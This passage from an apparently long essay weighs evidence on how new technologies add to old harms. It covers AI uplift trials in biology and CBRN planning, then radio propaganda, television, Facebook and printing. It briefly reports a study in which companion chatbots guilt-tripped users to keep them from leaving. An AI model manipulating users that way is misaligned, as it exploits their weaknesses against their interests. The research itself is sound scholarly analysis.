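Researchers can estimate the reporting rate by surveying a random sample of residents, including people who never went to the police. To estimate substitution, they need a comparison group of similar people or places that did not have the tool. Such groups sometimes exist by chance, as when television reached some towns before others, but in other cases researchers have to create them in an experiment.

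### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this kind of comparison into a procedure for judging AI. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and which the developer cannot take back. Critics had warned that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought that the two sides were talking past each other, because they were answering different parts of the question. Their framework, which they based on methods from computer security, has six steps:

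1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the technology.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk the technology adds, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

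Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular person), for example, did not deal with existing defences such as spam filters, which can catch these messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that the technology has increased the risk.

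They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, but considerable for faked intimate images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models can be adapted to depict a specific person, take little skill to use once adapted, and can run on a phone. The marginal risk is large here even though the interest harmed is old, so we can't tell from marginal risk alone whether a harm is new.

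The framework is also not neutral between the two theses, because it works best on the harms that the continuity thesis describes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover "unknown unknowns", since the first step requires somebody to have thought of the threat. The second step assumes an existing risk to measure. If a harm has no earlier counterpart, the existing risk is zero and all of the risk is marginal, so it makes no sense to say that AI has doubled it. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative. These would be hard to fit into the framework anyway, because there is no human attacker whose results with and without AI we could compare.

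### Trials in biology

The best experiments on marginal risk test whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology. Researchers often call this effect "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and because different research communities use it for different questions.

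In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information. Later trials with better models have had more mixed results.

The largest effects come from studies of work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, and everyone knew which group they were in, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

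The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, apparently because the novices asked the wrong questions or ignored good answers. Such a trial therefore measures people's skill with AI as well as the AI itself, and the measured effect could grow if people got better at using the same models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly gave about half of its 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, access to the leading models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted a series of practical tasks relevant to work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it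 (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success somewhat less likely with AI) to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but the effect could still be large enough to matter.

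Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

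*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) re-examines the conversations and notebooks from the trial and attributes part of the result to the models, which often gave wrong advice about a step that people could do entirely on a computer. Only about half as many participants as the original analysis implied had started the practical part of that task with a workable plan. The paper also reports that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. Many readers had taken the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly starts from the idea that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge.

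The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a larger effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on leading models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because writing a feasible plan is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured than to completing the laboratory work.

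The trial with the most participants, led by Amazon researchers, covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well as biological ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared plans by 527 people with limited scientific training, some of whom used an unreleased model and some only the internet. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Uplift counted as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the radiological plans met this demanding test. Amazon then added safeguards, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

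Experts judged that some AI-assisted plans in all four areas contained expert-quality instruction, from 19% of plans in biology to 69% in chemistry. Yet in three of those areas, the study did not confirm that AI gave a material advantage over the internet. A developer who tested only whether the model could give expert instruction would have warned of a risk in all four. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

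Together, these trials make it likely that AI now substantially helps novices with the parts of biology that they can do at a desk. It is much less certain how much AI helps them with laboratory work. The only large trial used models that are now more than a year old, and its organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Cyberattack and fraud

There are fewer controlled comparisons for cyberattacks, and the older assessments are out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free, and defenders could use the same AI to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

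Newer AI models find many more flaws in some critical software than earlier models did. This is strong evidence that AI has become better at finding flaws, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. If the software's developers find the flaws and repair them promptly, attackers may be worse off. If repairs take months, attackers could exploit the flaws in the meantime, particularly at hospitals and small firms that are slow to install updates. To measure the marginal risk from AI, researchers would need to have similar teams attack the same defended network, some with AI and some without, and let the defenders use AI as well.

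There are many totals for fraud but few comparisons. The FBI's totals for AI-related complaints, like the 900 cases in the invented example, include everyone whose case involved AI, and we don't know how many of those people would have lost money to an older version of the scam. The listening test by Barrington and colleagues compares cloned voices with similar human ones, but it measures whether people are fooled about who is speaking, not whether they go on to hand over their savings.

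Comparing languages might help show how much fraud AI adds. Voice cloning and machine translation became convincing in English well before they did in many smaller languages. If AI adds a lot of fraud, losses should have risen first where the software worked first, then elsewhere as it improved. If criminals are mainly replacing one method with another, the share of frauds that involve AI should follow that pattern, but total losses should not. Banks have the records to check this, although they would have to allow for differences in how willing customers are to admit being cheated.

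### Small margins and moving baselines

A series of small marginal risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model makes some kind of attack 5% more likely than the model before it. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor will find a small increase every time and may approve them all. After 20 models, the attack is about 2.65 times as likely as it was at the start (1.05^20). Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule for surveillance could likewise allow a series of smaller changes that together exceed tenfold.

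Adding up the risk that each model poses beyond what the internet already makes possible can also overstate the total. If two models offer the same help, an attacker who has one gains nothing from the other. Defences may also improve between one model and the next. We have to measure the total directly, against the world before any of the models existed.

But the internet without AI is disappearing. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the organisers had to block AI-written summaries from the search engines that the control group used. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a search setting that leaves such summaries out. Nearly everyone used to look things up with "the internet alone", but researchers now have to create that condition for a trial. If a future trial lets its control group use an ordinary search engine, both groups will be using AI, and the measured effect of AI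 will shrink even though its effect on the world has grown.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A company about to release a model can reasonably ask what it adds to the models already available, because withholding it would not remove the others. But every company can say that its own model adds little, and each may be correct even if the models together have made an attack much easier. A legislator considering rules for the whole industry needs to compare the present with a time before any of these models existed, and so does anyone who wants to know how AI has changed an old harm.

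Lists of known harms also change over time. Lee and colleagues classed deepfakes as a risk created by AI when they compared them with a 2006 list. Someone who codes 2030 incidents against a 2024 list will find deepfakes already on it and label them as old.

A laboratory trial could report both comparisons if it had a third group that used models from two or three years earlier. But if about 7% of the control group succeed, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. By the time they had recruited and tested 900 novices, the newest models in the trial would probably be out of date.

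## What radio, television and the internet did

Radio, television and Facebook each prompted warnings of serious harm, usually to children, and all three have been around long enough for researchers to test those warnings. Research on these media provides some of the best evidence that a new technology can injure people on a large scale. But many of the warnings look foolish now, and writers often cite them as a reason to doubt warnings about AI.

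### Addicted to the radio

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The heaviest consumers were more nervous, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. The number of radio sets Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940.

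Preston's comparison could not show that the dramas did the damage, because nervous children may simply have listened more. Few parents worry about radio drama today, and many would be delighted if their children chose it over a phone. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses Preston's study to introduce a pattern that has recurred with comics, television, video games and social media. It has four stages:

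1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people connect it with some trend that already worries them, such as delinquency. They tend to assume that it affects every child in the same way and that nobody can steer it.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain from being seen to protect children, so they take up the cause and ask scientists for answers.
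3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. They start again by asking whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children and which content.
4. **No progress, new panic.** The research is too slow to guide policy. Another technology becomes popular, and attention moves to that.

Comic books went through much the same process. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring in restrictions on their content. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed video games and song lyrics for it.

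Orben's account explains why alarm can rise and fall regardless of what the technology does. People also seem to judge technologies partly by how familiar they are. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience of a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. It cites Socrates, who thought writing would ruin learners' memories, and the scholar Conrad Gessner, who complained in 1565 about the flood of information from printing presses. If alarm depends this much on unfamiliarity, both the alarm and the calm that follows are weak evidence of whether a technology is harmful.

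The Payne Fund studies, a series of American research projects on children and films published from 1933, show that a panic can include sound findings. According to Orben, the researchers set out to learn how far the effects of films depended on a child's age, gender, experience and predispositions. In one project, the psychologists Ruth Peterson and L. L. Thurstone showed *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan, to schoolchildren in an Illinois town. The children became more hostile to Black people, and much of the change remained five months later. A popular book, *Our Movie-Made Children*, turned the series into a general indictment of the cinema, which has aged badly, unlike the finding about *The Birth of a Nation*.

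Some famous evidence of harm turned out to be exaggerated. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds* as a series of fake news bulletins about a Martian invasion, and newspapers reported mass panic. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about six million people heard the programme and that at least a million of them were frightened. His team interviewed 135 people, most of whom they sought out because the broadcast had upset them. In 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed out that a ratings service had telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only about 2% said they were listening to it. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio, which gave them a motive to make it look irresponsible. Some listeners were terrified, but there is little evidence of crowds in the streets.

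### Hate radio in Rwanda

Most of these early claims relied on comparisons between people who used a medium and people who did not, or on interviews with people who had complained. Natural experiments avoid some of the problems with this evidence, because who gets the technology depends on chance or geography.

In 1994 extremists in Rwanda's Hutu-led government organised the murder of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called the Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them, and made clear that the new government would not punish anyone who did. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Rwanda is so hilly that one village may receive an FM signal while the next does not, regardless of how the villagers feel about their neighbours. Yanagizawa-Drott used software to predict each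 village's reception from the terrain and transmitter positions, and measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted for crimes committed during the genocide. About 77,000 of them had belonged to or helped militias or other organised groups, and about 433,000 had acted as individuals.

Villages with better reception had more perpetrators. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, a typical difference between villages, was associated with a 12–13% rise in participation. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres could hear the station, even if they could not hear it well. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated from these figures that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, and for 29% of the militia violence. Most of the effect on militia violence came from broadcasts reaching neighbouring villages.

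Two findings give good reason to think this was more than coincidence. Reception of the other national station, the much less extreme Radio Rwanda, had no such effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result. A survey of about 2,400 households, which did not depend on prosecutions, also found that more children of surviving mothers had died where RTLM reception was good. The difference was mainly among boys, and the killers targeted men and boys more often than women and girls.

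The estimates for deaths are much less certain. Village-level figures for the whole country do not exist, so Yanagizawa-Drott assumed that deaths were proportional to prosecutions. This gives about 50,000 deaths, but he calls the assumption speculative. The calculation also does not account for what the organisers might have done without the station, such as relying more on meetings or leaflets.

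*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, makes the more basic objection that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans often listened in groups and gathered where the signal was good. One militia member used to sit on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. A re-analysis of the data by the same author, for the journal *Civil Wars*, also found that a statistical model predicted violence almost as well without data on reception as with it.

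The point about listening is fair, but it probably does not count against the result. If people in villages with poor coverage heard the station anyway, the villages differed less in listening than in reception, and the true effect of listening would be larger than the estimate. The prediction test is also weaker than it looks. Seat belts save lives, but knowing which drivers wear them barely helps to predict who will die this year, because so few will. Villages differed in many ways that affected the killing, so a cause responsible for a tenth of it could easily add little to a prediction.

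FIRE has better evidence for doubting the popular story that radio taught ordinary people to hate. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, and most told him that radio was not the main reason they had joined. He concluded that it had spurred on some hard-line men, who then went from house to house recruiting others. This fits the large effect on militias in neighbouring villages. However, the estimates also attribute about 6.5% of individual violence to RTLM, or roughly 28,000 perpetrators. That share is smaller than the militia share, but it comes from a much larger group, so more than half of the perpetrators attributed to the station were not militia members.

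### The same message in different places

In Germany, the political effect of radio reversed when control of it changed hands. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by the economist Maja Adena and four colleagues, also compared places with stronger and weaker signals. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its own side, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and his party took over the broadcasts. By the election in March, support for the Nazis was growing faster where people could hear the radio. The transmitters were the same, so the difference must lie in who controlled them and what they broadcast.

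Adena and colleagues then looked at denunciations of Jews and other antisemitic acts under the dictatorship. Radio propaganda increased these acts most in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured partly by whether residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. In places with little such history, propaganda seems to have reduced them. Because local history, unlike signal strength, was not close to random, something else about these towns might explain the different responses.

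In Rwanda, RTLM seems to have had more effect in villages where fewer people had been to school or could read, and where Tutsis were a particularly small minority. One explanation is that literate villagers could also read newspapers, some of which opposed the government.

These differences support the idea of amplification. Propaganda worked better in German towns with a history of antisemitism than in towns without one, as we would expect if it strengthened existing hatred rather than creating it from nothing. Murder and the wish to be rid of a minority both existed before radio, so these harms are old by the first of the five tests, whether a harm sets back a new interest.

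The radio may still have been important, because a small change in people's attitudes can decide whether a crowd riots. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who differ in how many others must riot before they join in. One person needs nobody, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person throws a stone, the second joins, then the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other needs two instead, nobody follows the first person and the only damage is a broken window, even though the crowd's attitudes are almost identical.

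A broadcast that made that one person willing to riot with one companion instead of two would have caused 99 more people to riot, while changing almost nobody's mind. This is a threshold effect like the one in the cost of surveillance, except that here the threshold lies in how people respond to each other. Asking what share of the violence a medium caused can therefore be misleading. An average of 10% could include some villages where RTLM added a few killers to many and others where there might have been no organised killing without it.

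### Television, votes and test scores

Researchers found that television had a substantial political effect in one case, but could not find a feared harm in another. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan studied Fox News, a conservative channel that began broadcasting in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies carried it in about 20% of the towns in the study. Whether a town had the channel depended heavily on its cable company. AT&T offered it in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which had signed its agreement later, offered it in only 7.5%.

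DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns where Fox News was available than in towns where it was not. Between 1988 and 1996, before the channel could have had an effect, the towns that later got it had moved towards the Republicans no faster than the others. They estimate that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationally. This effect was small compared with the overall swing to the Republicans of 3.5 points in their sample, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, and they conclude that the channel was probably decisive.

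The channel's persuasiveness is harder to estimate because it depends on who counts as a viewer. The channel persuaded 3–8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if viewers include everyone who remembered watching it in the past week, or 11–28% if they include only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition weakened it. Results this small can depend on the data and methods, and an earlier draft of the same study found no effect.

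The experiment measured only votes, so it doesn't show whether this was a harm. Newspapers had taken sides in elections long before cable television, and some voters may have been glad to hear a view that other channels neglected. To establish harm, we would need evidence that viewers or other citizens were worse off, for instance because the channel misled them.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, tested a more typical fear, that television damages young children's minds. American cities got television at different times, partly because the government stopped issuing licences from September 1948 to April 1952 while it dealt with interference between stations. In a city whose first station opened in 1954, pupils in their final year of school in 1965 had no television before the age of six, while eleven-year-olds had grown up with it.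 Using a national survey of more than 300,000 pupils in the relevant grades, they measured the gap in test scores between year groups in each city and compared those gaps across cities.

The best estimate is that each extra year of television before school raised later test scores by a tiny 0.02 standard deviations, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 per year. A child with four years of preschool television could therefore have lost up to about 0.12 standard deviations, but the severe damage that many paediatricians believed in is unlikely.

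The effect also varied between families. Television helped children most if their mother had not finished high school or their family did not mainly speak English at home. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that its effect depends on what a child would otherwise be doing. A child may learn more words from a programme in English than from an afternoon with nobody to talk to, but fewer than from being read to. For children with highly educated parents, the effect may have been negative.

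The counterfactual test of harm compares an afternoon of television with what the child would otherwise have done, so "is television bad for children?" has no single answer. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that they measured only the long-term effects of watching 1950s television in early childhood. Their result does not cover older children, obesity or violence.

### Facebook and students' mental health

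Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges in stages, and admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges to a long-running survey of students' health. They used difference-in-differences, a method that here compares the change at colleges that have just received Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. If, for example, an index of poor mental health rises by 0.10 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, the estimated effect is 0.08. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

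Facebook's estimated effect on students' mental health was 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this would raise the share of students with depression from 25% to about 27%. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more. Both findings suggest that Facebook made people feel worse by showing them other students' social lives. Students surely envied each other's social lives before Facebook, but those who stayed at home saw less of what they were missing.

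Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts the result. The first colleges to get Facebook were places like Harvard and Duke, while the last group included many community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. This gives us less reason to expect that the groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Excluding the first group lowers the estimate to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to an effect larger than the original estimate. The result also loses statistical significance without the last group.

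Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could make the effect look too small, because those students used Facebook for longer and more of them were at high risk. Eckles answered that if they were at higher risk, their mental health was also more likely to have followed a different trend even without Facebook. A second analysis in the study compares students at the same college who had spent different lengths of time there since Facebook's arrival. This analysis avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges, and Eckles does not assess it. On this evidence, some harm is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain. The study's estimate that Facebook explains about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades depends on even stronger assumptions.

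The site in the study also lacked most of what people now mean by social media. At first it had profiles and lists of friends but no news feed, and at most colleges its users were fellow students. We can therefore infer little from the estimate about an app that selects an endless series of videos by strangers.

### Twitter, Meta's experiments and phone bans

The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied whether Twitter contributed to hate crimes against Muslims in the United States. Twitter became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, so counties that happened to be home to more of the festival's followers adopted it earlier, and their residents still used it more years later. Müller and Schwarz found that these crimes rose more in those counties after Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in 2015. Twitter had been in use there for years without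 this effect, which suggests that it amplified a political message instead of generating hostility itself. The main weakness is the crime data, because American police forces report hate crimes voluntarily and many report few or none.

The largest true experiments in this field gave more reassuring results. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw for about three months. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Another experiment, with more than 23,000 Facebook users, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on how polarised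 users were.

These experiments are more reliable than a comparison between Harvard and community colleges, because people were assigned to groups at random. But they measure only the effect of changing one person's feed. Each participant's friends, relatives and newspapers stayed the same, and Americans had already been arguing about the candidates for years. If Facebook polarises a whole society by changing what politicians say and what newspapers cover, altering one person's feed for three months will not undo that. In Rwanda, radio reception in neighbouring villages accounted for more of the militia violence than reception in the village itself, and an experiment that randomised individual listeners within a village would have missed nearly all of that effect. Critics also noted that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so even the unaltered feed in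 the experiments differed slightly from the usual one.

Governments have since begun to take the technology away from some people, so researchers can also study the effects of removing it. In 2025, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 secondary schools in England and found that pupils at schools that restricted phones had no better mental wellbeing than pupils at the other schools. Pupils with restrictions used their phones less during lessons and breaks, but not clearly less over the whole week, so the result doesn't show that phones are harmless.

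Also in 2025, David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a phone ban in Florida's schools by comparing schools where pupils had used phones a lot with schools where they had not. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially for Black pupils, as schools enforced the ban. In the second year, test scores improved and unexcused absences fell. So the ban seems to have helped pupils learn, but to have done some harm to those punished for breaking it. We can't tell from either study whether smartphones caused the long decline in teenagers' mental health.

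Australia went further in December 2025, when a law took effect requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Researchers can compare children just under 16 with those just over, who are otherwise very similar. But this comparison has the same weakness as Meta's experiments. A fifteen-year-old who leaves a platform loses much less if all her friends leave too, and a sixteen-year-old whose younger friends have gone may stop using it anyway. To measure these effects, researchers would need to compare Australian teenagers with those in similar countries without such a law, and would again have to assume that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

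### The printing press

Printing has the longest record of any mass medium, and historians still disagree about how much it changed. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that Europe's move from manuscripts to print was a revolution that historians had failed to acknowledge. Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text, but a printer could produce hundreds of near-identical copies. Scholars in different cities could then consult the same table or map, compare it with others and send in corrections. In her view, the "fixity" of printed texts helped make modern science possible and helped the Reformation last where earlier heresies had not.

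Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printed books were full of errors, and pirates reprinted them without permission. Galileo published his telescope discoveries in Venice in 1610, and an unauthorised edition appeared in Frankfurt within months. Readers could not assume that a book contained what its author had written. Johns argued that print became fixed and trustworthy through people's efforts rather than through the press itself. Printers' guilds, booksellers and learned societies, helped by licensing rules, spent generations working out whom to believe.

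They agree on more than this suggests. Eisenstein did not claim that a press could reform a church unaided, and Johns did not deny that Europe in 1700 was very different from Europe in 1450. But they credit fixity to different causes, which matters for the dispute about AI. If fixity comes from the press, we can partly predict a new technology's effects by examining the technology. If it comes from guilds and learned societies, we also need to know who will control the technology and what rules they will make. The German case supports Johns, since the same radio network worked against the Nazis in 1930 and for them in 1933.

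Printing also helped people to do harm. Europeans believed in witches long before Gutenberg, but the idea of witchcraft as an organised conspiracy with the devil was mostly confined to a few theologians and inquisitors. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches, was printed in the 1480s and went through many editions. Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024) studied 553 cities in central Europe between 1400 and 1679. They found that trials became more likely after new editions of such manuals, and that cities also followed the example of neighbouring cities that had held trials. The message in Rwanda spread in a similar way, reaching some people directly and others through their neighbours.

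However, printers would have been more likely to bring out a new edition of a manual when people were already worried about witches, so the worry might explain both the edition and the trials. The timing also rules out any simple explanation, because the worst persecutions came between about 1560 and 1630, long after the *Malleus* first appeared. Religious conflict, bad harvests and weak courts all seem to have mattered. Sceptics used the press too. The physician Johann Weyer published an attack on witch-hunting in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published another in 1631.

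People had been executed for imaginary crimes before 1480, but print let a magistrate who had never met an inquisitor learn the whole procedure, including what questions to ask under torture. By the second test, this is new only if nobody could have taken the same step before, and a magistrate with enough money could have ordered a handwritten manual, so it was not new. But print made such manuals cheap, and some of the people who died would probably have lived if the instructions had stayed in a few monastery libraries.

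### What false alarms can show

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that so many earlier panics "failed the test of time" that we should be even warier of current fears about social media. This is the most common lesson drawn from this history. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* is more cautious. It notes that people went through cycles of alarm about privacy with early portable cameras and, much later, with drones, then got used to them. It argues that it would not be surprising if some of today's concerns about AI faded too.

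This is reasonable but incomplete. Some fears would have arisen whatever the technology did, and we should discount them. Such fears may also be more common now, if *Social media and moral panics* is right that social media make people more prone to panic.

Past technology panics are a poor guide to whether a new warning is right, because people usually call a fear a "panic" once they think it was mistaken. A list of panics therefore includes pinball machines and comic books but not the warnings that proved correct, and it will always suggest that the next warning is wrong. In May 1994, US defence officials considered jamming the broadcasts of the Rwandan radio station RTLM and rejected the idea as ineffective and expensive. Hardly anyone would list concern about RTLM as a technology panic, but any fair record of warnings about the media would include it.

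Concern can also fade because somebody has dealt with the problem. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained that "instantaneous photographs" and newspapers had invaded private life, and they proposed a legal right to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to help a young woman whose portrait a flour company had used in its advertisements without her consent. The state passed a law against the practice the next year, and other states gradually recognised similar rights. People got used to cameras whose use the law had restricted, so it would be wrong to count the early concern as a false alarm.

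The historical record is also biased because only survivors can write it. This doesn't affect the case of comic books, because a generation of ruined children would have left plenty of evidence. It does matter when people use history to judge whether a technology could wipe out humanity. Historians can exist only if humanity has survived every technology so far, so they would find a record of survival whether the earlier dangers had been small or large. Past survival is still some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

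Some precautions can be worthwhile even if most warnings turn out to be false. Suppose that nine warnings in ten are false, each precaution costs $20, and the one real danger would cost $1,000 if nobody acted. Acting on all ten warnings costs $200 and prevents a loss of $1,000, provided the precautions work. If each precaution costs $150, acting on all ten costs $1,500, which is more than the loss it prevents. Deciding whether to act therefore requires knowing the size of the real harm and the cost of preventing it, as well as the share of false alarms.

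Orben objects that people who call for precaution tend to think about a technology's harms and forget its benefits. If an American city had banned preschool television in 1950, children from homes where nobody spoke much English would have been the most likely to lose out. But waiting has drawbacks too. Orben quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who wrote that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". The estimate for RTLM appeared twenty years after the genocide, and the one for Facebook appeared eighteen years after the site opened at Harvard.

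## Persuasion, deception and attachment

Chatbots have been widely used for only about four years, so researchers know little about their long-term effects on people's beliefs. But researchers can run better experiments on chatbots than anyone ran on radio, because one program can hold thousands of conversations under controlled conditions.

### What counts as manipulation

Persuading someone, in the ordinary sense, means giving them reasons that they can examine and reject. A falsehood is an untrue statement, even if the speaker believes it. Manipulation is harder to define, but it can be defined as changing what someone believes or does by exploiting a weakness in their judgement instead of giving them reasons. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described it more narrowly as hidden influence, in which someone exploits another person's weaknesses without their noticing.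 The broader definition also covers guilt trips, which people often notice and give in to anyway.

Manipulation in this sense does not require lying. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner, respond when users say goodbye. In around two-fifths of farewells the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty. Conversely, a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date because of an error in its training data has misinformed them without manipulating them.

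### The appetite for falsehood

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the best-known argument that AI will change little about false news, which is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already easy to write, and most go unread. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small and very active group sees most of it. People in this group tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they look for stories that suit them. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. More misinformation would matter only if many people wanted it and could not find it.

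Simon and colleagues also doubt that better fakes will matter much, since forgers already had Photoshop and journalists can use AI too. They argue that reliable content is so much more common that, to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content. This is a very demanding test of harm. If AI raised the false share of what people read from, say, 2% to 4%, reliable news would still dominate, but people would be reading twice as many falsehoods.

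The argument from demand works best for falsehoods that people seek out. Sharon Brightwell was not looking for a false story about her daughter when a stranger phoned her with one. Simon and colleagues accept that scams may be a separate problem, and that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. In a footnote, they also set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people and then feeding them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative".

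### Recordings as a check on liars

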